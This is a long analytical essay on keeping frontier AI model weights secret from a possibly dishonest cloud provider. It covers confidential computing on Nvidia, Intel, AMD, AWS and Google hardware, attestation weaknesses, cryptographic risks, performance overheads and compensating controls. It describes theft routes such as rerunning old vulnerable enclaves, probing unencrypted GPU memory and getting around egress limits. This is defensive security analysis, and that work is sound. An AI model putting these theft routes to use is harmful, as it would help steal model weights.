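Suppose the owner approves a program in March, discovers a serious flaw in June, and replaces it with a corrected version. The provider can keep the March version, since the file isn't secret. If the KMS still accepts that version's measurement, the provider can run it on a genuine machine, obtain the data key with a genuine attestation, and use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another name for a TEE).

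The owner can defend against this by removing the old measurement from the list of approved software, but it can't always do so immediately. If hundreds of servers are still running the old version when it is removed, any that restart will be unable to load the model. If the owner updates the servers gradually, the KMS must accept both versions until the update is finished. The provider runs the data centre and could prolong this period by finding reasons to delay the update. An owner that takes the threat seriously would set a deadline and accept some lost capacity.

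The KMS should also refuse processor firmware versions with known flaws, although Shen and Qin's attack defeats that check on AMD's Milan processors.

Removing a version also doesn't help if the provider has already used it to obtain a data key. The owner can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but the old key still decrypts any copy of the old file.

### Copied files and the NSA's warning

The provider can copy the encrypted file at any time, and when the contract ends the owner can't confirm that every copy is gone. Without the key, a copy is useless for now, but an attacker may keep it until it can be decrypted, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic say decryption could become possible through a later break-in at the KMS, a mathematical breakthrough, or more powerful computers, including quantum computers. Destroying old keys protects against the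 break-in but not against the other two.

A mathematical breakthrough became a more immediate concern on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies assessed that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but they called for industry and government to upgrade quickly.

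The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It called the AI discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. This is more alarming than the joint statement but doesn't contradict it, since a threat can be serious without being immediate.

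The agencies did not disclose which algorithms the discoveries affect. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies use widely. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA does not say anyone has broken or weakened them. None of these methods is currently approved for use on these networks.

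There are hints that the discoveries concern elliptic-curve cryptography, a common type of public-key encryption. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger thezvi attributes unpublished advances to both OpenAI and Anthropic. He also reports that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve, the day after the warning. Neither point is official confirmation.

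The NSA's warning came two days after Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. One result was a theoretical quantum attack that beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than anyone uses. An unnamed US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA still recommends the lattice standards.

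If the undisclosed discoveries concern elliptic curves, the encrypted weights are not directly at risk. An owner would normally encrypt them with a cipher such as AES, which uses one secret key and does not rely on elliptic curves. AES with a 256-bit key is among the algorithms the NSA wants operators to adopt.

The key release is more exposed, because the KMS sends the data key to the TEE with public-key encryption and the provider's host carries the message. A provider could save this message, perhaps a few kilobytes, together with the encrypted file. If someone later broke the public-key method, the provider could recover the data key and decrypt the weights without attacking AES or the TEE. Replacing the public-key method later would protect only later messages, so an owner worried about this has reason to adopt a post-quantum method now. The owner could combine it with an older method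 so that an attacker would have to break both.

The harm from a late decryption depends on the model. A competitor would gain little from a ten-year-old model, and probably not much from a three-year-old one. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might stay dangerous for longer, unless equally capable models had become freely available.

If the signature method used for attestation were broken, the provider could from then on forge attestations without opening a server, though the break wouldn't decrypt anything the provider had already recorded. Intel's processors sign SGX and TDX attestations using P-256, the curve that Google and Mozilla are reportedly leaving.

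A signature method built into a chip may be impossible to replace. *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (The Block, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" and that buyers who ignore this may have to replace the equipment. The US government has given its own agencies until 2031 to move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures. Servers that a cloud company installs today could still be running then, so an owner negotiating a long contract should ask which signature method the servers use for attestation and who would pay to replace them.

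## How far current confidential computing meets those requirements

No hardware on sale in late 2026 appears to meet all of these requirements for a terabyte-sized model. Nvidia's recent GPUs come closest when paired with Intel or AMD processors, because the companies that vouch for those chips don't usually run the data centre. Amazon's and Google's own accelerators fall further short, because the company that operates the chip also vouches for it.

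### Nvidia GPUs beside Intel and AMD processors

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP let the owner trace the attestation back to Intel or AMD, but their protection stops at the host processor. Nvidia extended this protection to accelerators with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and has kept it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how data reaches the GPU. The GPU can't read the protected virtual machine's memory, so the weights pass through an unprotected part of host memory called a bounce buffer. The virtual machine first encrypts them with a secret key it has agreed on with the GPU. Anyone who controls the host can read the buffer, but it holds only encrypted data. The GPU copies the data into its own memory and decrypts it.

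Each message also uses a fresh starting value, so the same weights look different when encrypted each time they cross the link. This avoids the repeating patterns that researchers exploited in host memory. The GPU rejects messages that have been recorded and resent.

In confidential mode, the GPU also disables the test connections and performance counters that engineers normally use to look inside it. A technician can normally control the whole server remotely through its management processor, a separate small computer, but the GPU gives this processor only basic information about the card's health. Nvidia provides a development mode that turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025). An owner's key management service (KMS) would therefore refuse to send it a decryption key.

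The GPU's attestation depends on a key that Nvidia builds into the chip, and the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia makes AI models too, but its staff don't have free access to Microsoft's server rooms, so a theft would probably need people at both companies.

However, the owner can't check much of Nvidia's work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how outside researchers tried to piece the design together from fragmentary information. Only one component, the GPU's kernel module, was open source. The researchers had to speculate about some of the parts they couldn't test.

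### What Nvidia excludes

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the company that runs the machines among the parties that must not get unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. It also lists what the system does not protect against: physical attack, side channels (indirect clues to secrets, such as timing or power use), flaws in the inference software, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

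Nertney and Mandakolathur promise somewhat more. They exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks, so their promise covers basic ones, such as attaching a listening device to the link between the host and the GPU or to the wires of the host's DDR memory. The promise looks sound for the link but not for DDR memory, because Chuang and colleagues used such a device there to extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD machines. The host handles the weights before the GPU does, and the GPU cannot protect them from a weakness in the host's memory.

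An owner worried about its provider is safer relying on the broader exclusion. Nvidia's design should stop an administrator who controls the hypervisor, or a technician working alone with a recorder on the GPU link. Nvidia does not commit to stopping an operation that has the backing of the provider's executives and a hardware laboratory.

### Whether the weights in GPU memory are readable

Two papers from June 2026 disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts the weights in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted the whole time they are in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues write that the weights are unencrypted in HBM and protected by access controls, so someone who physically probed the memory could still recover them.

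Asad and Grunseid make their claim only in passing. Their list of what confidential mode encrypts includes copies between the host and the GPU, commands to the GPU, and traffic between GPUs, but not HBM. They studied speed and took the security as given.

Nvidia's documents support Jain and colleagues. Nertney and Mandakolathur, who cover both Hopper and Blackwell, describe encryption on the paths into and out of the GPU but never state that it encrypts HBM. One sentence mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean that HBM is encrypted but could also refer to data moving between the two memories.

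Nvidia's 2025 release notes are stronger evidence that Hopper GPUs and the B200, the main Blackwell data-centre chip, do not encrypt traffic between the GPU and its memory. Nvidia says in the notes that the RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper Blackwell card with its memory chips outside the GPU's package, encrypts this traffic. The entries for Hopper and the B200 are otherwise similar but contain no such statement, and Nvidia would probably have mentioned the protection if these more expensive chips had it. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, also describes everything inside an H100 as running "in plaintext" once the GPU has decrypted its inputs.

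The weights in HBM are therefore almost certainly readable on Hopper, and very probably on the B200. It is still unclear whether they are readable on Rubin. Nvidia calls Rubin's protection the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it encrypts data on the links within the rack, but that doesn't imply that data in memory is encrypted.

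Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. The RTX PRO 6000 shows that a GPU can encrypt its memory traffic and still be useful, although its memory is only about a fifth as fast as a B200's. The slowdown from encrypting HBM is therefore uncertain, and chip makers may yet decide to accept it.

Unencrypted HBM is hard to probe because it sits inside the GPU's sealed package. A failure of the access controls may be the more practical danger. An attacker who found a serious flaw in the GPU's firmware, or obtained the key Nvidia uses to sign it, might be able to read the weights with software alone, because no encryption protects them if those controls fail.

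### Models that need several accelerators

When a model has to be split across eight GPUs, the traffic between them needs protection as well as the GPUs themselves. On Hopper, an owner can attach eight GPUs to one protected virtual machine, but Nvidia leaves the traffic on NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted. That traffic is mostly intermediate results, but a long enough recording of it could in principle reveal the weights. Recording it would be difficult because NVLink carries hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a crowded server.

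An eight-GPU Hopper server also has too little memory for the terabyte model from earlier. Its H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, so the model would need two servers. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA, which bypasses the host processors, but Nvidia's confidential mode is incompatible with it. Asad and Grunseid explain that the data instead has to go from the first GPU through both hosts to the second GPU, using the slow encrypted path at each end. They did not measure how much this would slow a model down.

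Blackwell solves both problems for a model of this size. It encrypts NVLink, and eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the weights and several hundred gigabytes of working data. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this arrangement in August 2025, but Nvidia's software release that month still allowed only one B200 per protected virtual machine, a limit that Nvidia called temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had eight B200s running together.

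Rubin extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs, so larger models could run entirely inside it. Tech Edition lists Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI among the cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, but not Amazon or Google. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, but a provider can adopt the technology without a particular tenant using it, and Anthropic's first SpaceX contract was for a data centre built before Rubin existed.

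### When the provider vouches for itself

When Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs, no outside company vouches for the hardware. Amazon designs and operates Trainium and controls the system that isolates customers from each other, so its executives could order a false attestation that the weight owner's key management service would accept.

AWS's isolation system, Nitro, gives operators no way to log in. Amazon moved storage, networking and management off the server's main processor and onto cards it designed, leaving only a small hypervisor behind. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS has also included its guarantee about operator access in its service terms, so violating it would breach AWS's contract with customers as well as damage its reputation.

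AWS commissioned a review of the design from NCC Group, published in 2023. NCC Group examined the claims that no employee can log in to the underlying host, that no administrative interface exposes a customer's content, and that the hosts run only signed software from an authorised deployment system. It found no gaps, which is good evidence that an administrator with normal permissions would have no way to access a customer's content.

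The review is weaker evidence about AWS as an organisation. The reviewers did not inspect every machine, and a machine can depart from a sound design. AWS has also had more than three years since the review to change the software, and the current Trainium chips are newer than the review. An annual review would catch accidental weaknesses, but executives could install altered software after one review and remove it before the next.

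To detect such a change, an owner would need the source code of Nitro's software, a reproducible build to compare with it, and an attestation signed by someone other than AWS. AWS does not offer this combination. In 2024 it said it planned to let customers send encrypted data directly to its Trainium2 chips, which would protect the weights as they pass through the host, although the chip that decrypts them would still be Amazon's own design.

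Whether a model's owner can check a Google machine without relying on Google depends on the hardware. Google's Confidential VMs use AMD or Intel processors, some with an Nvidia H100 attached, and an owner that rents one can check the chip makers' signatures itself. The large clouds also run attestation services that do the checking, and Nvidia's 2023 paper on the H100 mentions Microsoft's and Google's as options. These services save work, which may tempt an owner to use them, but an owner that relies on its provider's service is trusting the provider to report accurately on its own machine.

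Google's TPUs have the same problem as Trainium. An open design for the root of trust would help a little. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have developed one called Caliptra, which anyone can inspect for mistakes or hidden functions. But inspecting the design doesn't show that a provider's chips follow it.

| System | What it isolates | What it encrypts during use | Who vouches for it | Main gap for a distrustful owner |
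|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine on the host processor | Host memory | Intel or AMD | Physical attacks on memory |
| Nvidia Hopper | Up to eight GPUs | The link to the host | Nvidia | Readable HBM and NVLink traffic |
| Nvidia B200 | Up to eight GPUs | Links to the host and between GPUs | Nvidia | HBM very probably readable |
| Nvidia Rubin | A rack of 72 GPUs | Links across the rack | Nvidia | Unclear whether HBM is readable |
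| Google Confidential VMs | A virtual machine, in some cases with an H100 | As for the chips inside | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | As for the chips inside |
| AWS Nitro with Trainium | A customer's virtual machine and its accelerators | Little public detail about Trainium | AWS | AWS controls the root of trust |
| Google TPUs | Depends on the service | Little public detail | Google | Google controls the root of trust |

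### What the protection costs

The 4% to 8% loss that Chrapek and colleagues measured on H100s shrank as they processed more requests together and gave the model longer inputs. They also tested Intel processors without a GPU, where TDX reduced Llama 2 7B's throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% on one processor with a batch of six requests. The loss rose to 12% to 24% when they split the work across two processors in the same server, partly because the hardware had to encrypt all data passing between them.

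Asad and Grunseid found the same pattern on GPUs. They ran each test with and without protection on one server with eight B200s and an Intel host. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if confidential computing appears to have low overhead, but they published unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

| Model | B200s | Requests at once | Conditions | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
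| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 16 to 64 | Standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 16 to 64 | Standard software, no overlapping of steps | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 1 to 32 | Modified software | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | 32 | Modified software, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 | Modified software, 2,048-token answers | 2.8% to 3.6% |
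| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 | Modified software, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

The GPU's arithmetic was hardly any slower, and most of the loss on a single GPU came from the host sending it instructions. Each instruction took about 3.5 microseconds to send without protection and 15.7 with it, because protected instructions have to pass through an encrypted channel. One common program sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, so the extra 12 microseconds per instruction added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step and cut throughput by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of instructions once and having the GPU replay it.

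The 34% to 39% loss came instead from copying each finished token back to the host. Standard software does this while the GPU starts work on the next token, but under confidential mode the copy had to finish first, so the GPU sat idle. Nemotron-3-Super can't overlap these steps even without confidential mode, so confidential mode slowed it little. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, and the loss on a single GPU nearly disappeared.

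Encrypting NVLink reduced its bandwidth by roughly 10% to 18%, and software can't remove that overhead. GPUs that share a model exchange the most data while processing the prompt. Prompt processing is a larger share of the work when answers are short, which is why the performance loss reached 14.4% with 256-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the performance loss for long answers, because fewer GPUs had to exchange data.

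Loading a model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid report one comparison in which data moved from host to GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, an accelerator would take 36 seconds instead of 2.4 to receive its 125 gigabytes of the terabyte model. This hardly matters for a model that then stays in memory for weeks. A standard called TDISP should eventually let the GPU read the protected memory directly, without a bounce buffer, but it wasn't available on their system.

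At a 3% loss, the site with 1,375 copies in the earlier example would need about 43 more to serve the same number of people. That is a real expense when accelerators are scarce, but it is small enough that speed alone no longer seems a good reason to leave a valuable model unprotected. Jain and colleagues relied on older figures of 10% to 20% extra delay to explain why confidential computing has seen limited use.

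Frontier developers have other reasons to hesitate. They write their own inference software, so they would have to make these changes themselves. Confidential mode also disables the tools that show engineers where a GPU is losing time, which makes it harder to keep speeding up the software. Neither study tested a terabyte model. The largest model Asad and Grunseid used had 397 billion parameters, and all their tests ran on a single server.

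### Apple's and Google's private AI services

Apple and Google already use similar methods at scale to protect their users' data. An iPhone can send requests it can't handle itself to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it. Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect and lists every approved version in a public log. It also removed the tools that would let its staff log in to the servers. The servers delete the user's data after answering.

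Google's Private AI Compute, from 2025, does much the same with Gemini models on TPUs. The user's device checks the attestation before it sends anything. The operator of each service also owns the model, so neither service needs to protect the weights from the company that runs the machines.

Several of their methods would still help a model owner. The owner's KMS can take the phone's role and release the key only to software on a public list. If someone at the provider or the owner got a harmful version approved, outsiders would at least see a new entry on the list. Removing remote login restrains administrators whether they are after conversations or weights. Apple also takes detailed images of its server components before installing them and has an outside observer watch part of the process. For weights, the model owner would want to choose the observer, because the provider's honesty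 is in doubt.

Apple's defence against targeting protects model weights much less well than it protects user data. Requests pass through a relay that hides who sent them, so an attacker who has taken over one server can't direct a chosen person's requests to it. He gets only the requests that happen to arrive, which are a tiny fraction of all users' data. But every group of accelerators that serves the model holds a copy of the same weights, so a thief who breaks into any one of the 1,375 groups has the whole model. Deleting data after each answer doesn't help either, since the weights have to stay loaded.

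Apple had the advantage of designing its own chips, servers and software together. It may lose some of that advantage as the service grows. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that Nvidia's GPUs will help expand Private Cloud Compute. Apple would then depend on Nvidia's root of trust for part of the service, as would a model owner using those GPUs.

### Whether frontier developers use it for their main models

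Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that it serves its main models in a way that would keep the weights secret from a dishonest cloud provider. The system Anthropic described in June 2025 was still being built and relied on the provider's hypervisor. Jason Clinton later said that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud, but he did not say whether they included confidential computing on the accelerators.

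The closest public example is Google's April 2025 announcement that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own data centres, on Nvidia Blackwell servers with confidential computing. Google would then be a model owner whose weights sit in someone else's building, and it chose hardware that an outside company vouches for. This product is separate from the main Gemini service, which runs largely on Google's own TPUs in data centres that Google controls.

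## Compensating controls when the provider must be trusted

In October 2025, a month before publishing his longer argument, Oliver Habryka debated Dave Kasten, another LessWrong commenter, about what it means that cloud companies don't offer zero-trust serving. Habryka took it as strong evidence that Anthropic's hosts could copy Claude's weights if they really wanted to. Kasten thought it showed very little, because many companies have to trust their cloud provider and make up for it with compensating controls, measures that reduce a risk when the preferred protection is unavailable. He said Habryka had given no reason to think those controls were inadequate.

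Kasten also pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft employ former state hackers whose job included attacking zero-trust networks, so even the preferred protection would need other controls around it. The large providers run clouds for the US government's top-secret data, and presumably know a lot about guarding against their own staff. He argued that the risk would be much lower if Anthropic had checked that Amazon's protections against insiders were sound and stayed in force. Combining several imperfect controls can also reduce the risk. A thief who has to get past four controls, each with an even chance of stopping him, succeeds only about 6% of the time.

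Habryka answered with a simple attack in which an Amazon executive who wants Claude goes to a server and dumps the weights from its memory. Habryka said that nobody he had spoken to in computer security thought an ordinary cloud data centre could stop the executives who ran it. He said a company could build one that did, and the top-secret clouds might qualify, but he understood that Claude ran in the ordinary kind. The 6% figure depends on the four controls failing independently. An executive who commands the people who run all four can switch them all off, which raises his chance of success to close to 100%.

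Neither man had direct evidence. Kasten believed that Claude's weights sat inside a locked-down TEE, but in June Anthropic had described its system of this kind as unfinished. Habryka relied on conversations, including some with one or two Anthropic employees who were noncommittal. He offered to bet at 2:1 odds that an independent expert would agree with him, which makes sense only if he thought he was more than two-thirds likely to win.

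A commenter on Habryka's November post made a more technical version of Kasten's argument, saying that being near a machine does not give someone access to its data and that AWS's Nitro servers have no administrator account to take over. Habryka replied that a "mildly sophisticated" team with unlimited access to the hardware could read the weights from a typical rack. The commenter is probably right about an insider who only has a badge, while Habryka is probably right about a team with tools, time and permission to be there.

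### Keeping people away from the machines

A cage is a locked enclosure around one customer's racks in a hall that other customers may share. It limits physical access to that customer's servers to a short list of people, rather than everyone with a badge for the hall. At Colossus 1, where Anthropic rents all the capacity, the outer walls can serve the same purpose. If the provider keeps the list and the keys, though, a cage stops only the technicians who aren't on the list. A cage also doesn't stop an administrator who works remotely.

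OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) lists two-person rules, under which nobody works on a server alone, among conventional security measures for AI data centres. Suppose a site has 200 technicians, two of whom would steal together. If a computer picks a random pair for each job, the chance of picking those two is 1 in 19,900. At the six repairs a day estimated earlier, they would wait about nine years on average for a job together. If technicians can swap shifts, the two might be able to work together the next day. Most of the protection comes from the random pairing, which whoever sets the rota can remove.

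The equivalent for administrators is to require a second person to approve each sensitive command. The US National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as one, copied a large number of secret files.

Vetting reduces the number of likely thieves on the provider's staff, which makes the other controls more effective, but the owner of the weights can't rely on it alone. Background checks can find debts, criminal records and foreign ties, but they are much worse at predicting what someone will later decide to do. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance, and so did Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023.

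OpenAI also lists a ban on bringing devices that can store data into or out of the building. This is hard to enforce because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. The ban also has to cover broken equipment, since a technician could hide the weights on a drive, claim it had failed, and send it out for repair, so OpenAI's list includes rules for destroying data. Searches at the door are a reasonable defence against a technician acting alone, but guards who work for the provider can let an executive's team through without searching them.

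### Finding out that someone had access

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a server. Technicians have to open servers to repair them, so at six repairs a day the site would have about 2,200 broken seals a year, nearly all with an innocent explanation. The owner would have to match each one to a repair it knew about, and a thief could still tamper with a server during a genuine repair. OpenAI suggests research into systems that cut off the data centre or wipe its data when they detect tampering. These would act without waiting for someone to read a report, but a false alarm could shut down part of the service.

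Access logs and camera footage are more useful if they go straight to the owner, so that nobody at the provider can edit them first. Each log entry can also include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an old entry leaves a mismatch. The owner can then detect changes made after receiving the log, but not entries that were false when written.

Someone also has to notice signs of misuse in the records. According to The Next Web, when contractors at data-labelling companies misused their access to Anthropic's models in 2026, the route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. A thief with access to the weights would have needed much less time to copy them.

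### Fewer sites and copies

An owner can reduce its exposure by keeping the weights at fewer sites. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of a successful theft. With twenty sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18%, and with three sites it is about 3%. Cutting the number of copies within a site helps much less, because the same technicians look after all of them and a thief needs only one.

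Demand for computing power pushes developers to use more providers, and Anthropic already spreads Claude across several clouds. As a compromise, a developer can restrict only its most dangerous models to a few trusted sites. OpenAI plans something similar for the data centres it sets up with foreign governments. It says it will review each deployment because some advanced models may pose risks that certain environments can't handle.

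Releasing decryption keys only when a server needs them also limits the loss, because the encrypted copies in storage stay unreadable. This can't protect copies that are already running, for which OpenAI's post proposes remote "kill switches". A dishonest provider could block the shutdown command, so a safer design would have each server erase the weights unless the owner regularly renews its permission. A long network failure would then take the model offline, and a thief who had already copied the weights would still have them.

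### How much an egress limit helps

Anthropic introduced an egress limit, a cap on outgoing data, with its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first version as preliminary and the idea as more experimental than most of the other new controls. Anthropic aims to get the limit low enough that it would probably detect a thief before he finished copying the weights, even if he had otherwise compromised its systems.

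Copying the one-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. The owner can keep lowering the bandwidth limit until it starts to block answers to customers. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes of text each, sends out 4 megabytes per second. At that limit, copying the weights would take about 2.9 days.

To use the whole limit on outbound data, the thief would have to block every customer's answers, which the owner would notice at once. If he used only a tenth of it, he would need 29 days to copy out the weights. Storing each weight with half as many bits would halve the file and the time, but would probably make the model somewhat worse.

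The limit is much stronger if the owner applies it to each group of accelerators instead of the whole site. If the million tokens a second came from the 1,375 groups in the earlier example, each group would send out about 2.9 kilobytes per second, and a thief confined to one group would need almost 11 years to copy the weights. Real groups also send logs and other data, so the owner would have to set the limit somewhat higher, but the theft would still take far longer than the 2.9 days possible under a site-wide limit.

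These numbers matter much less against the provider. If the provider runs the switches that enforce the limit, its administrators can raise the limit or route the data around it. If the owner enforces the limit in its own software on a standard server, someone who controls the hypervisor can copy the weights without going through that software. A technician with access to the data can avoid the network altogether by copying the data to a portable drive and carrying it out. At a gigabyte per second, filling a one-terabyte drive takes about 17 minutes.

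A provider that wants the model for itself may not have to move the weights out of the data centre, since it can run a copy on its own accelerators there. An egress limit is therefore mainly a defence against outside hackers. It could also slow an administrator working alone, if his only way to get the weights out is through a network that someone else monitors.

### Contracts and liability

A contract can ban the provider from inspecting the weights, require it to report any access, and give the owner a right to audit. Like the deterrents discussed earlier, these terms mainly influence executives.

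Cloud companies commonly cap what they owe a customer when something goes wrong. Amazon's standard agreement sets the cap at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic will have negotiated its own terms, but if they used the same formula and its $110 billion commitment to Amazon were spread evenly over ten years, the cap would be about $11 billion. That is under 0.4% of the value of a $3 trillion company and far less than the penalties in the earlier examples. However, a court might not apply the cap to deliberate theft, and most of the damage to the provider would come from criminal charges and lost customers.

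The value of an audit right depends on the access it gives. Amazon has long refused to let ordinary customers tour its data centres because each one holds many customers' data. It offers them reports by outside auditors instead. A customer that spends billions can probably get better terms. The most useful term would be the right to visit unannounced, because executives who know when an inspector is coming can finish stealing the weights before the visit.

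### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported doing

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards included more than 100 new controls. An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to have "equivalent security controls". It names nine of these controls, including role-based access, audit logs, penetration testing (simulated attacks) and approval for access to model deployments.

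None of the nine is a specific physical measure such as a cage, seal or camera. Anthropic considered physical attacks, but its examples are break-ins at its offices and coercion of its employees. One item on the partner list, "insider threat protections", could include strict physical measures, but Anthropic doesn't explain what a partner must do to meet it or how Anthropic checks. The list therefore supports Jason Clinton's statement that the ASL-3 protections apply in the cloud, but it doesn't show that they would stop a determined provider.

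In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of starting one to three ambitious security projects. The candidates, listed in its archive *Previous goals* (2026), included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout its model research and development, and a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs. Anthropic chose two other projects instead. The first is a small mock-up of its work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. The second is a method for checking that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, which is meant to detect sabotage and wouldn't reveal that someone had copied the weights.

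The mock-up took longer than planned, and in May Anthropic moved the deadline for its first phase back by more than four months. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototypes and begun using some of the controls. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work".

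The same update added goals for physical security at data centres and for what Anthropic calls platform security, as part of a programme due by July 2027. Anthropic said these areas matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal servers, which are rented without the provider's hypervisor. The provider's administrators then can't use a hypervisor to read the weights, though they may still control the firmware. Anthropic leaves some details out of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell how much of this would apply in Amazon's or Google's buildings.

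Under OpenAI's 2024 standard, cloud engineers and data-centre technicians without authorisation must not be able to reach model weights, even if someone has recruited them or stolen their credentials. The standard does not address an operation ordered by the provider's executives. OpenAI said the six measures still needed research and investment.

A month later, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described the security of the company's research computers. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI required several people to approve access to unreleased weights, restricted outgoing traffic, used private network links and had detection methods that it didn't disclose. This is good evidence that OpenAI had put some of its plans into practice for its own staff, but weaker evidence about the provider, because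 the system ran on Microsoft's cloud.

OpenAI has since advertised jobs that are closer to the problem. Its *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* would oversee cameras, alarms and mantraps (pairs of doors that let one person through at a time) and travel to sites for audits. Its *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* would set common standards across many different data centres. The notices show that OpenAI wants a say in how the buildings work, but not which buildings already meet its standards, or whether OpenAI or its landlord would control the cameras.

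### When the evidence comes from the suspect

Suppose Amazon sends Anthropic a month of access logs, and they show nothing unusual. If a technician had stolen the weights, there might be a 70% chance that the logs would show it, so Anthropic could lower its estimate of such a theft from, say, 1% to about 0.3%. But if Amazon's executives had ordered the theft, they would have made sure the logs looked normal. Clean logs are therefore almost no evidence against a theft ordered by executives, and Anthropic's estimate of that should stay near 1%.

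In November, Habryka raised the same problem with cameras and reported machine locations. The provider could also replay old footage. More logs and cameras under the provider's control wouldn't fix this, because the owner would still rely on the provider's records to check the provider's claims.

The owner can independently check some of what the provider reports. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server that replies within a one-millisecond round trip can't be more than 100 kilometres away. This test would detect a server in another country, but not one in a back room of the same building. To check a camera, the owner could ask a technician to unplug a randomly chosen server in view of it. If the right server goes offline at that moment, the camera is probably showing the right rack. Frequent tests would make a long deception harder, though the owner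 would learn little about what happened between tests.

Kasten's argument needs the most support here. He allowed that Anthropic might have ensured that Amazon's protections worked and stayed in force. Anthropic can do that fairly well for protections against technicians and administrators, because Amazon's management also wants to catch any who abuse their access and has little reason to lie about it. For protections against Amazon's executives, Anthropic needs evidence from someone those executives don't control.

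### Getting someone else to watch

Stationing its own guards at the site may be the owner's cheapest way to detect a secret operation by the provider's executives. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock would take about ten employees per site. If each employee costs $150,000 a year, guarding twenty sites would cost $30 million a year, about 0.3% of the $11 billion a year in the Amazon example. The guards wouldn't reduce the site's computing capacity. The executives could order them to leave, but that order would alert the owner.

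The provider may object because guards in a shared hall would also be near other customers' machines, though this objection is weaker at a site that one developer rents entirely. The guards would also be new insiders, and a thief could try to bribe one. They would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a suspicious repair, and they couldn't see what an administrator does remotely.

Independent auditors cost less but see less, because they are on site only during visits. If executives need a week to set up and carry out a theft, one surprise visit on a random day of the year has about a 2% chance of falling in that week. Monthly surprise visits would raise the chance to about 21%, though the auditor could still miss the theft by inspecting the wrong hall. Auditors are better at finding lasting weaknesses, such as bad locks and careless procedures. The owner should choose and pay them,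 since an auditor who depends on the provider for work has a reason not to offend it.

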